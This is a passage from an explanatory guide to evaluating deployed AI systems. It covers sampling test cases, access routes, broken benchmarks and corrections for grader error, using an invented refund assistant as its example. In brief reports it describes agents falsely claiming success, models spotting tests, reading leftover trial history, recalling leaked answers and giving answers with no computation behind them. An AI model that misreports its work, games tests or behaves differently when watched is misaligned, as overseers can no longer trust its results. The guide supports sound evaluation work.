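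One likely reason is that a single model played every patient. It had the full scenario and could describe symptoms easily, so it could not reproduce the range of things that people forget, misunderstand or ignore. Evaluators who want to use simulated users should first compare them with real users on the same tasks.

### How far the medical result carries over

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, about 16 months before the study was published, and companies have since released much stronger models than the three it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them would also do better. The participants were also acting out symptoms for £2.25, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly.

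Newer work suggests that developers can reduce at least part of the loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who were describing their own health problems, to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

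This fits the finding that people leave out symptoms unless somebody asks, but it does not replicate the earlier study. Breda and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, checked the system's list against diagnoses that participants later reported receiving from a clinician, and only 1,228 participants reported one. They did not measure what participants concluded, which is where Bean and colleagues found the larger loss.

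Some trials measure what happens to patients, which a model's score on medical questions cannot establish. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where researchers randomly gave some clinicians AI assistance and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistance and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI assistance, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. The researchers also found no sign of harm from the AI.

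### Code that passes its tests

Software seems easier to evaluate than medical advice because a program can check the result automatically. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent writes a code change, which counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests. In practice, a project's maintainers also have to accept a change before it becomes part of the software.

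A comparison from March 2026 measured how far apart these two standards are. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions depend on the reviewer and the circumstances.

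To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores from the automated tests were on average 24 percentage points higher than those from the maintainers' decisions, compared with about 35 points without it. By the adjusted figures, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something elsewhere in the software or did not properly solve the problem.

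Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work, so the researchers did not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. They noted that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The sample covered 95 of the 500 problems, the maintainers had to work without some of their usual automatic checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stronger models have since replaced. The researchers objected to assuming that an agent with a score of 60% can resolve 60% of real problems, but they did not conclude that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

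For a company that plans to merge AI-written code, the relevant end-to-end test runs to the merge decision, including any revisions. (An automated grader can also be wrong by its own standard, which needs a separate correction.)

### Why the access route matters

An evaluator who asks realistic questions can still test a different system from the one people use. The public usually reaches a model through an app or a website, while researchers often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send thousands of questions automatically. The company may add instructions, filters, search tools and saved memories to the app but not to the API.

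*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI platforms before the US midterm elections. Testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took their questions word for word from popular Google searches. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

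Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web. If so, the missing safeguards cannot explain much of Claude's error rate. The clearest way to settle such a dispute is to send the same questions through the developer interface and the web in the same week and publish both error rates.

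The objection was reasonable in principle, since companies do build election features around their models. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information, and estimates that about 0.5% of US conversations in Claude's consumer app concern elections or voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership to display polling places and registration rules, supplied by the organisation Democracy Works, when people ask about them. A test that bypassed such a display would underestimate how well the product informs voters. But API results are directly relevant to businesses that build their own chatbots through the API.

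Controlled comparisons have found that results can differ a great deal between a model's chat app and its API, though not in a consistent direction. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to two OpenAI models through both ChatGPT and the API, three times each. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of answers through ChatGPT and 54% through the API, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% through ChatGPT and 77% through the API. Asking for more information seems to help people who leave out symptoms. The medical content differed much less, so an API test could be adequate for checking which conditions a model mentions but misleading about how it conducts a conversation.

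Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found larger differences in conversations about conspiracies and delusions. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and agreement with delusions, through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The gap was smaller and reversed for ChatGPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour in the chat interface. When the researchers retested one API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed.

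These figures come from 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and another AI model played the user, so they may not match what real users see. Still, the reversals in both studies mean an evaluator cannot measure the difference between routes once and correct every later API result by the same amount.

### Matching the test to production

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to reproduce its memory, tools and filters. It gives an API as an example of realistic access, which is accurate if the deployed product uses that API with the same settings. For a consumer chatbot, the evaluator would need to test the app itself, or show that the API gives the same results.

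Researchers usually start each test in a fresh session, so they can easily overlook the effects of a system's memory. Pu and colleagues also used fresh sessions, and they note that saved conversations, medical records and personal settings could widen the differences they found. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. A test in a fresh session with no personal details could not reproduce such a failure.

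Giving an agent the same permissions it has in production makes a test more realistic but less safe. Singapore AISI recommends isolating the test so that it cannot affect live systems. But if the evaluator removes the agent's permission to delete records to make the test safe, the evaluator cannot find out whether the agent would delete them in production. A better approach is to keep the permission and give the agent a copy of the records.

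The checklist below uses the invented refund assistant as its example. If the test setting cannot match production, the evaluator should report the difference next to the results.

| Item | What to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access route | The app, website or API that users have, with the same model version, settings and hidden instructions | Send requests through the retailer's chat page, and do not send them straight to the model |
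| Memory | Saved history and anything else that carries over between sessions | Include customers who come back to an earlier complaint |
| Tools | The same tools, or copies that return the same data, delays and errors | Use a copy of the order database that still has its incomplete records |
| Filters | Every check on what goes into the system and what comes out | Leave the fraud filter on and record the valid refunds that it blocks |
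| Permissions | The same rights to read, change, pay and delete, inside an isolated copy | Let the assistant approve refunds of up to $100 in payment software that moves no real money |

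## Building the set of test cases

Even a faithful copy of the production system gives misleading results if the evaluator sends it the wrong requests. The right requests depend on what the evaluator wants to know, so it helps to keep four separate collections of test cases. The examples in this table come from the invented refund assistant.

| Collection | Source | Purpose | How to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
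| Random sample | Real requests drawn at random, such as 400 from last month | Estimate the failure rate | A rate with a confidence interval |
| Edge cases | Unusual requests that employees find or write, such as a refund split between a gift card and a credit card | Find weaknesses | Failures grouped by type, with no claim about how common they are |
| Regressions | Requests that an earlier version got wrong, such as valid claims it refused under the old 14-day policy | Guard past fixes | Every case that fails again |
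| Harmful failures | Attempts to cause a failure that the managers have ruled out, such as a payment to a stranger's account | Check limits | The number of attempts and each failure |

### Sampling by expected use

Software engineers chose tests in proportion to real use long before chatbots existed. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, helped create software reliability engineering. One of its main tools is the operational profile, a list of the tasks a product performs and the probability of each. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa describes a call-forwarding service whose testers had 500 test cases to allocate. Processing faxes made up 17% of expected use, so they assigned 85 of the cases to it.

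Bertolino, a software-testing researcher, contrasts testing by operational profile with coverage-based testing, in which testers try to exercise as much of the program as possible, including parts that customers rarely use. Testing by operational profile quickly finds the failures that users would meet most often. A random sample of requests is similar to this approach, while a collection of edge cases is closer to coverage-based testing.

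Customers can type anything to an AI assistant, so nobody could write out its full operational profile. A random sample of requests from the logs reproduces the profile without anyone having to write it out. A team with no logs can often find a substitute. Musa points out that the business side of a company usually holds more data about use than its engineers realise. The invented retailer could use the refund requests that its employees handled in the past, although customers may write differently to a chatbot.

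Some of the best evidence for random sampling comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave in real use. For types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI also has difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, but they cover only disallowed content, such as harassment. For the types of disallowed content they cover, the difficult prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while the random sample got it right 92% of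 the time.

The method predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and its worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors mainly to differences between their test set-up and production, so even a good sample of test cases can give inaccurate predictions if the set-up doesn't closely match the deployed system.

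### Cases that somebody chose

A random sample contains few unusual requests, so evaluators have to look for them. Singapore AISI suggests mapping all the categories and variations of a task, then selecting cases from each. Edge cases can look easy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, includes a task in which a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the Q3 plan. Alice has sent two emails with the same subject, and the agent fails if it forwards one without asking which the user meant.

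The team adds cases to the regression collection as it fixes failures. It can also add difficult cases once the system handles them well. Anthropic advises that a system should pass nearly all of the cases in this collection, so that any drop in the score is a warning. The team runs the whole collection before each release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes doing this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules.

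In tests for harmful failures, the number of attempts matters because a determined attacker will try more than once. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A system that withstands 99% of attacks would withstand all of 100 independent attacks only about 37% of the time.

### Why the scores must not be pooled

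OpenAI publishes results for both difficult and ordinary prompts, and they differ greatly. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model gave unsafe replies to 17.8% of difficult prompts about harassment. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break its harassment policy. That rate is roughly 300 times lower, so an average of the two would not describe the model's behavior on either kind of prompt.

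An evaluator can weight each group of requests by its share of traffic to combine the groups' results. Suppose the invented retailer sorts last month's requests by a fixed rule. Refunds for one item bought with one card count as routine and make up 95% of traffic, and the other 5% are edge cases. The evaluator draws 200 requests at random from each group and finds 4 failures among the routine requests and 48 among the edge cases.

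- Raw rate: (4 + 48) / 400 = 13%
- Weighted rate: 0.95 × 4/200 + 0.05 × 48/200 = 0.019 + 0.012 = 3.1%

The raw rate would lead the managers to expect 1,300 wrong decisions a day, but the weighted estimate is about 310. Edge cases make up half of the tests and only a twentieth of the traffic, so they have too much influence on the raw rate. If the evaluator tested 400 edge cases instead of 200 and the assistant failed on the same share of them, the raw rate would rise to about 17% without any change in the assistant.

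A raw rate can even make the wrong version look better. The new version in this table does better on edge cases but worse on routine requests.

| Invented version | Failures in 200 routine requests | Failures in 200 edge cases | Raw rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4 | 48 | 13% | 3.1% |
| New | 10 | 30 | 10% | 5.5% |

By the raw rate, the new version looks like an improvement, but it would make about 240 more wrong decisions a day.

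Weighting works only if the tests in each group are a random sample of that group. If employees had invented the 200 edge cases, or picked the hardest ones they could find, the 24% failure rate would not apply to the edge cases customers send, and weighting it by 5% would not correct that. The traffic shares also have to be right. If edge cases were 10% of requests instead of 5%, the current version's weighted failure rate would be 4.2%.

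The same technique can help with rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a random sample of one million. They suggest deliberately sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that choice. (Oversampling also helps with small groups of users.)

### Writing one test case

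A usable test case specifies more than a question. The kettle request from the invented example could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund |
| Starting state | The database shows a $40 kettle, delivered 12 days before the test date, paid for with one card and not yet refunded. The policy allows 30 days for a claim |
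| Success criterion | The payment records show exactly one refund of $40 to that card, and no other order has changed |
| Reference solution | The steps an employee took to refund the kettle in the test software, which the grader marks as a success |

The evaluator has to restore the starting state before every trial. If the refund from the first trial stayed in the database, the assistant would be right to refuse a second one, and the grader would wrongly record a failure. Leftover data can also make a system look better than it is. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from earlier trials.

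Each test case must also give the system enough information to work out the success criterion. Anthropic describes tasks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but had to exceed it to pass. Claude models followed the instructions and failed, while models that ignored the stated target did better.

A reference solution proves that the case is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct result. In Anthropic's experience, when a strong model fails every one of many trials on a case, the cause is more likely to be a broken case than an incapable model.

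Finally, two experts who independently judge whether a result passes should reach the same verdict. If one employee of the invented retailer counts the 30 days from the order and another counts them from the delivery, the evaluator needs to clarify the criterion. But deleting every disputed case from the random sample would make the sample easier than real traffic, because customers do send ambiguous requests. It is better to keep these requests and agree on an acceptable response, such as asking a clarifying question or passing the request to an employee.

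### Balanced sets

If a test checks that a system does something when it should, it also needs cases where the system should not do it. When Anthropic was developing web search for Claude, it wanted the model to search only when a question called for it. A test made up entirely of questions that need a search would have given a perfect score to a model that searched every time. The team therefore included questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and others that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the model's instructions and the tests.

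The hypothetical retailer would have the same problem if it tested only invalid claims, since an assistant that refused every claim would get a perfect score. Adding valid claims exposes that fault. But a set with equal numbers of each does not reflect traffic either, so the evaluator should report the error rates for valid and invalid claims separately.

### Starting small and estimating a rate

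Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures rather than wait until they have hundreds. Early in development, changes often have effects large enough to detect with a small set. This is good advice for improving a system, but such a set, however large, cannot be used to estimate the failure rate, because it contains only requests that have already gone wrong.

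Testing on past failures can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose the invented assistant has a 2% chance of failing on any request, and the team collects 50 requests on which it failed. If the team reran the same version on those requests, it would probably pass about 49. A new version that was no better would therefore seem to have fixed nearly everything, unless the team also reran the old version for comparison.

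Even rerunning the old version doesn't make the comparison fair when that version fails the same requests every time. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and two older models on a fixed set of jailbreaks and said the older models' lower scores were expected because the prompts had been written to defeat earlier models. The difference in scores on such a set can exaggerate how much safer the new model is.

To estimate a rate, the evaluator needs a random sample, usually of more than 50 cases. If the invented assistant handled 50 random requests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, or 580 wrong decisions a day. The retailer could start with a few dozen past failures during development and then draw several hundred random requests before deciding whether to launch. (The exact number depends on how precise the estimate has to be.)

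### Faulty tasks

Published benchmarks contain many broken tasks. Rabanser and colleagues excluded 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, because an earlier audit had found errors in them. *SABER* (2025) describes contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks, and retail tasks with the instruction to "pay with the credit card" when the customer had several on file. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists other faults, such as answer keys that required agents to cancel flights when the policy did not allow it.

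The agents were significantly more accurate on the remaining 26 tasks than on the full set. Their stated confidence also matched their results better, because a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected many of the tasks, partly in response to outside audits.

Expert review does not catch every fault. The 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified came from a clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests rejected any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description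 never mentioned. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes tests that required an exact error message that the task did not state.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 to be broken.

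Broken tasks can make scores too high as well as too low. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro rejected correct code, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Evaluators should read some of the successful trials as well as the failed ones, because they will otherwise miss tests that are too lenient.

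Correcting the faults does not always change the results much. *D3-Gym* (2026) revised 12 tasks in a benchmark of scientific data analysis, and scores typically changed by only one or two tasks. To find out how much the faults matter, evaluators have to correct them and score the systems again.

### Missing users and private data

Even a random sample of the logs misses anyone the logs don't record. Suppose the invented assistant makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 200 are wrong, and another 300 customers give up before it decides, so the logs leave them out. If 150 of those customers had valid claims, the assistant failed 350 of 10,300 customers, and the failure rate is 3.4% instead of 2%. The retailer should therefore sample from all conversations that customers start, including unfinished ones. Complaints can't replace this sample because user feedback, as Anthropic notes, is sparse,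 self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

Privacy rules create other gaps. Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. Their rates apply only to the remaining conversations, and an organisation that sampled its own logs this way would need to report the same kind of limit.

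Singapore AISI advises evaluators to collect as little personal data as possible and to anonymise it early. But anonymising data can change a test's result. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, but OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details had caused some false alarms. In the invented refund example, replacing every name with "CUSTOMER" would hide whether the person asking for a refund owns the account. Giving each person a consistent made-up name would protect their privacy and preserve that distinction.

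### Leaked answers

A model may do well on a public benchmark because it saw the answers during training. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for knowledge of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. In OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

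OpenAI recommends private test cases written by experts, or at least password protection for published ones. Rabanser and colleagues favour tests that generate new variations, for example by renaming fields in a database, which makes looking up a fixed answer less useful. A retailer's own refund requests are unlikely to be public, but its engineers could still leak test cases by copying them into the assistant's instructions as examples. Hiding some of the test cases from the engineers would prevent this.

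### Synthetic cases

Teams that lack real cases often have a language model write synthetic ones. Singapore AISI recommends starting from good examples, creating variations of them, and then checking the results with experts and against real user logs. Without that check, the synthetic cases may be less messy than real ones, with every customer writing in complete sentences and remembering their order number.

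The system under test may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to give the tests away.

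A large set of synthetic cases is also less informative than it seems if the cases are variations on a few ideas. *Task Success Is Not Enough* generated its 201 tasks from 47 templates, with four or five tasks for each. It based its statistics on templates instead of tasks, because a system that fails on one variation is likely to fail on the others too.

Old public conversations can be a better substitute for recent private ones than invented conversations are. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions are too imprecise for setting a strict limit, but they may be enough to show an outside evaluator which failures are likely to be common.

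### Ageing

Test cases go out of date. Some of the excluded τ-bench tasks referred to dates that had since passed, which made the customers' requests impossible. The kettle request would go wrong in the same way if the test case gave a fixed delivery date but the software used today's date, because after a month it would be correct to refuse the refund. The evaluator can prevent this by setting the test software's clock to a fixed date, but still has to update the case when the refund policy changes.

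A random sample becomes less representative over time because people start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues often saw misbehaviour rates vary more over the lifetime of one model than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during that time. They suggest using the most recent conversations, though this risks missing seasonal patterns. For example, the invented retailer might find far fewer conversations about returned gifts in a sample from November than in one from January.

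Collections of difficult cases can also become too easy. OpenAI retired several of its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text in a web page or document to try to take control of a model, because recent models passed nearly everything. A collection meant to find weaknesses then needs harder cases. But making a random sample harder, even one the system passes completely, would stop it from representing real requests. When the evaluator replaces an old sample with a recent one, running the same version of the system on both will show how much of any change in the score comes from the change in requests.

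## Grading results and correcting for the grader's errors

Even with well-written test cases, the results can be wrong because graders make mistakes. The examples in this table come from the invented refund assistant.

| Grader | What it can judge | Cost | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Facts with a definite answer, such as whether $40 reached the right card | Almost nothing per trial, once somebody has written it | Rejects correct results in an unexpected form, or accepts wrong ones that its author didn't foresee |
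| Model | Free text, such as whether a message explains the refund policy correctly | A small fee per trial | Takes confident language as evidence of success, or gives different verdicts on the same text |
| Person | Anything within the person's expertise, such as whether a disputed claim deserved a refund | Minutes of skilled work per trial | Gets tired, or disagrees with other experts |

Anthropic advises teams to use programs wherever possible, models where a program can't do the job, and people mainly to check the other graders.

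### Checking the result instead of the system's report

A grader that only reads the conversation depends partly on the agent's own account, which is often wrong when the agent has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 conversations from τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), where a program checks the final state of the database. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 48% of the failed retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that did not exist. The figure was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. But telecom was the only set of tasks where the customer could do this, so something else about it may explain the difference.

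Advani asked five language models to read the conversations and tell false claims of success from real successes. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random false claim as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing would give 50%. The models tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success, and the best combination of model and instructions, which hid the agent's final message, reached 64%. Giving the same model the complete task specification produced 63%. The stronger models that have since replaced all five may be harder to mislead, but querying the database avoids the problem.

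### When to grade the path as well

Anthropic warns against requiring agents to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they often find valid approaches that the evaluator didn't expect. In one τ²-bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but the test marked this as a failure.

Some steps, such as checking a customer's identity, matter even when the result is right. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 re-examine successes on τ-bench for six kinds of fault, including breaking the airline's or shop's policy, misstating it, and inventing data. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 27% to 78% of successes had at least one fault. When only successes without faults were counted, Mistral-Large-3's score on retail tasks fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose score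 fell from 61% to 27%.

People reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags. This shows that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but not how many faults it missed, because nobody reported a similar review of the successes it had not flagged.

An agent can also give the right answer without computing it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) traced where agents got the values in their answers to professional tasks. It found no traceable computation behind 10 of 21 passing results from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 1 of 22 from Claude Opus 5. A grader that sees only the answer can't detect this, and an agent that skips the computation may fail when the data change.

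The invented retailer could therefore require the assistant to verify the customer's identity before paying, without specifying whether it looks up the order or the policy first.

### How CORE-Bench's score rose from 42% to 95%

Grading programs can also be badly wrong, as happened in late 2025 with CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%, with no change to the model.

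Anthropic attributes the rise to corrected faults and a less restrictive scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account from the team that runs the leaderboard, separates the two effects. Switching to Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78% under the original grading, and correcting the grading and tasks raised it to 95%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from changing the system being tested.

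The team ran each task three times by hand and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of another run. The grader accepted any answer within that range. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader wrongly rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. Other tasks were vague enough to have several valid answers. The team regraded eight tasks as correct and removed one because its dataset was no longer online.

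These faults were much harder to notice when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored around 20%. As agents improve, grading errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures, so it makes sense to examine those failures before concluding that a system has reached its limit.

The corrected score is also hard to compare with others. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official leaderboard, gives a manually validated score only for Opus 4.5, though the same faults may have affected other models' results. The new scaffold, Claude Code, also did not help every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42% with it and 51% with the original scaffold.

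### Validating a model grader

Suppose the invented retailer wants to know how often its assistant misstates the refund policy in messages to customers. A program can't easily judge this, so the retailer asks a language model to grade the messages. Before relying on the grades, it should test the grader:

1. Draw a random sample of messages and set half of them aside.
2. Have experts grade every message without seeing the model's verdicts or each other's.
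3. Run the model grader on the first half. Compute its catch rate, the share of true failures that it fails, and its false-alarm rate, the share of good messages that it wrongly fails.
4. Read the messages on which the model and the experts disagree, and revise the grading criteria. Anthropic suggests grading each criterion separately and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.
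5. Run the revised grader on the half set aside and report those rates.

The last step needs fresh labels because the team fitted the criteria to the first half. If the results are poor and the team revises the criteria again, it needs another fresh set.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. If 3% of messages are wrong, a grader that passes every message is 97% accurate but catches no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a grader can look accurate mainly because the system it grades is usually right.

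The catch rate is also hard to measure when failures are rare, since 500 random messages would contain only about 15 failures. The retailer can add failures from earlier audits to the sample, as long as employees found them without the model grader's help. Failures that the grader flagged would make its catch rate look close to 100%.

### Deriving the correction

Suppose the tests show that the hypothetical retailer's grader catches 80% of wrong messages and mistakenly fails 5% of good ones. It then grades 10,000 messages, 300 of which (3%) are truly wrong.

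- True failures caught: 0.80 × 300 = 240
- Good messages wrongly failed: 0.05 × 9,700 = 485
- Observed failure rate: (240 + 485) / 10,000 = 7.25%

The observed rate is more than twice the true rate, and two-thirds of the messages that the grader failed were fine. To recover the true rate, write the observed rate as the sum of correct catches and false alarms:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

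Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 3%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

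The observed rate can also be too low. With this grader, it equals the true rate when 20% of messages are wrong and is too low when more than 20% are, because missed failures then outnumber false alarms. The grader also makes improvements look smaller. If the retailer halved the true rate to 1.5%, the observed rate would fall only from 7.25% to about 6.1%.

The formula requires the grader's catch rate to be higher than its false-alarm rate. If the two were equal, the grader would fail good and bad messages equally often, and its verdicts would contain no information about the true failure rate. The formula gives a negative failure rate when the observed rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate. This can happen by chance when failures are rare, or because the false-alarm rate has changed since the test.

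### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The catch rate and false-alarm rate are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Call the observed rate r, the true rate t, the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate a. If the model grades n messages, and experts have labelled F failures and G good messages to test it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + t² × c(1 − c)/F + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/G] / (c − a)²

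The three terms in the first bracket come from the messages graded, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. (Lee and colleagues adjust this interval to work better with small samples.) The table applies the formula to the invented example.

| Method | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
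| Raw rate from 10,000 automatic grades | 6.7% to 7.8% |
| Corrected rate, if the grader's two rates were known exactly | 2.3% to 3.7% |
| Corrected rate, with 100 labelled failures and 400 labelled good messages | 0.1% to 5.9% |
| Corrected rate, with 100 labelled failures and 4,000 labelled good messages | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| Employees grade 500 random messages and find 3% wrong, without the model | 1.5% to 4.5% |

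The raw rate's interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the true value of 3%. Grading more messages automatically would narrow the interval further without moving it closer to 3%.

Most of the uncertainty in the third row comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all messages are good and a small error in estimating that rate affects thousands of them. The retailer would therefore gain much more from labelling extra good messages than from labelling extra failures.

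The retailer would do better to estimate the failure rate directly from 500 random messages graded by hand than to use those labels to correct the model's grades. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI answers. None of the seven model graders they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human grading alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a small model was accurate enough. Correction is most useful when the grader is accurate and neither success nor failure is rare, so it is less useful for a deployed system that fails 3% of the time.

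### Combining human and automatic grades

The retailer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of grade. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, studied a family of methods called prediction-powered inference, which start from a human-graded random sample and use automatic grades to adjust for bad luck in the draw. One version, known as PPI++, uses this formula:

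estimate = human failure rate in the sample + w × (automatic failure rate in the large set − automatic failure rate in the sample)

Suppose the invented retailer's employees grade 500 random messages and find 18 failures, or 3.6%. The grading model marks 8% of the same 500 messages as failures, but only 7.25% of another 10,000. The sample seems to contain slightly more bad messages than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 3.6%. The weight w that gives the most precise estimate is about 0.31, which makes the estimate 3.6% + 0.31 × (7.25% − 8%), or about 3.4%.

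The weight, w, depends on how closely the automatic grades follow the human ones. If the automatic grades were useless, w would be close to zero and the estimate would be close to the human rate. The original method fixes w at 1, which in this example would make the estimate less precise than human grading alone.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human grades that would give an equally narrow interval without any automatic ones. With a true failure rate of 3%, the retailer's effective sample size would be about 650, so 10,000 automatic grades would be worth about 150 human ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the automatic grades cost.

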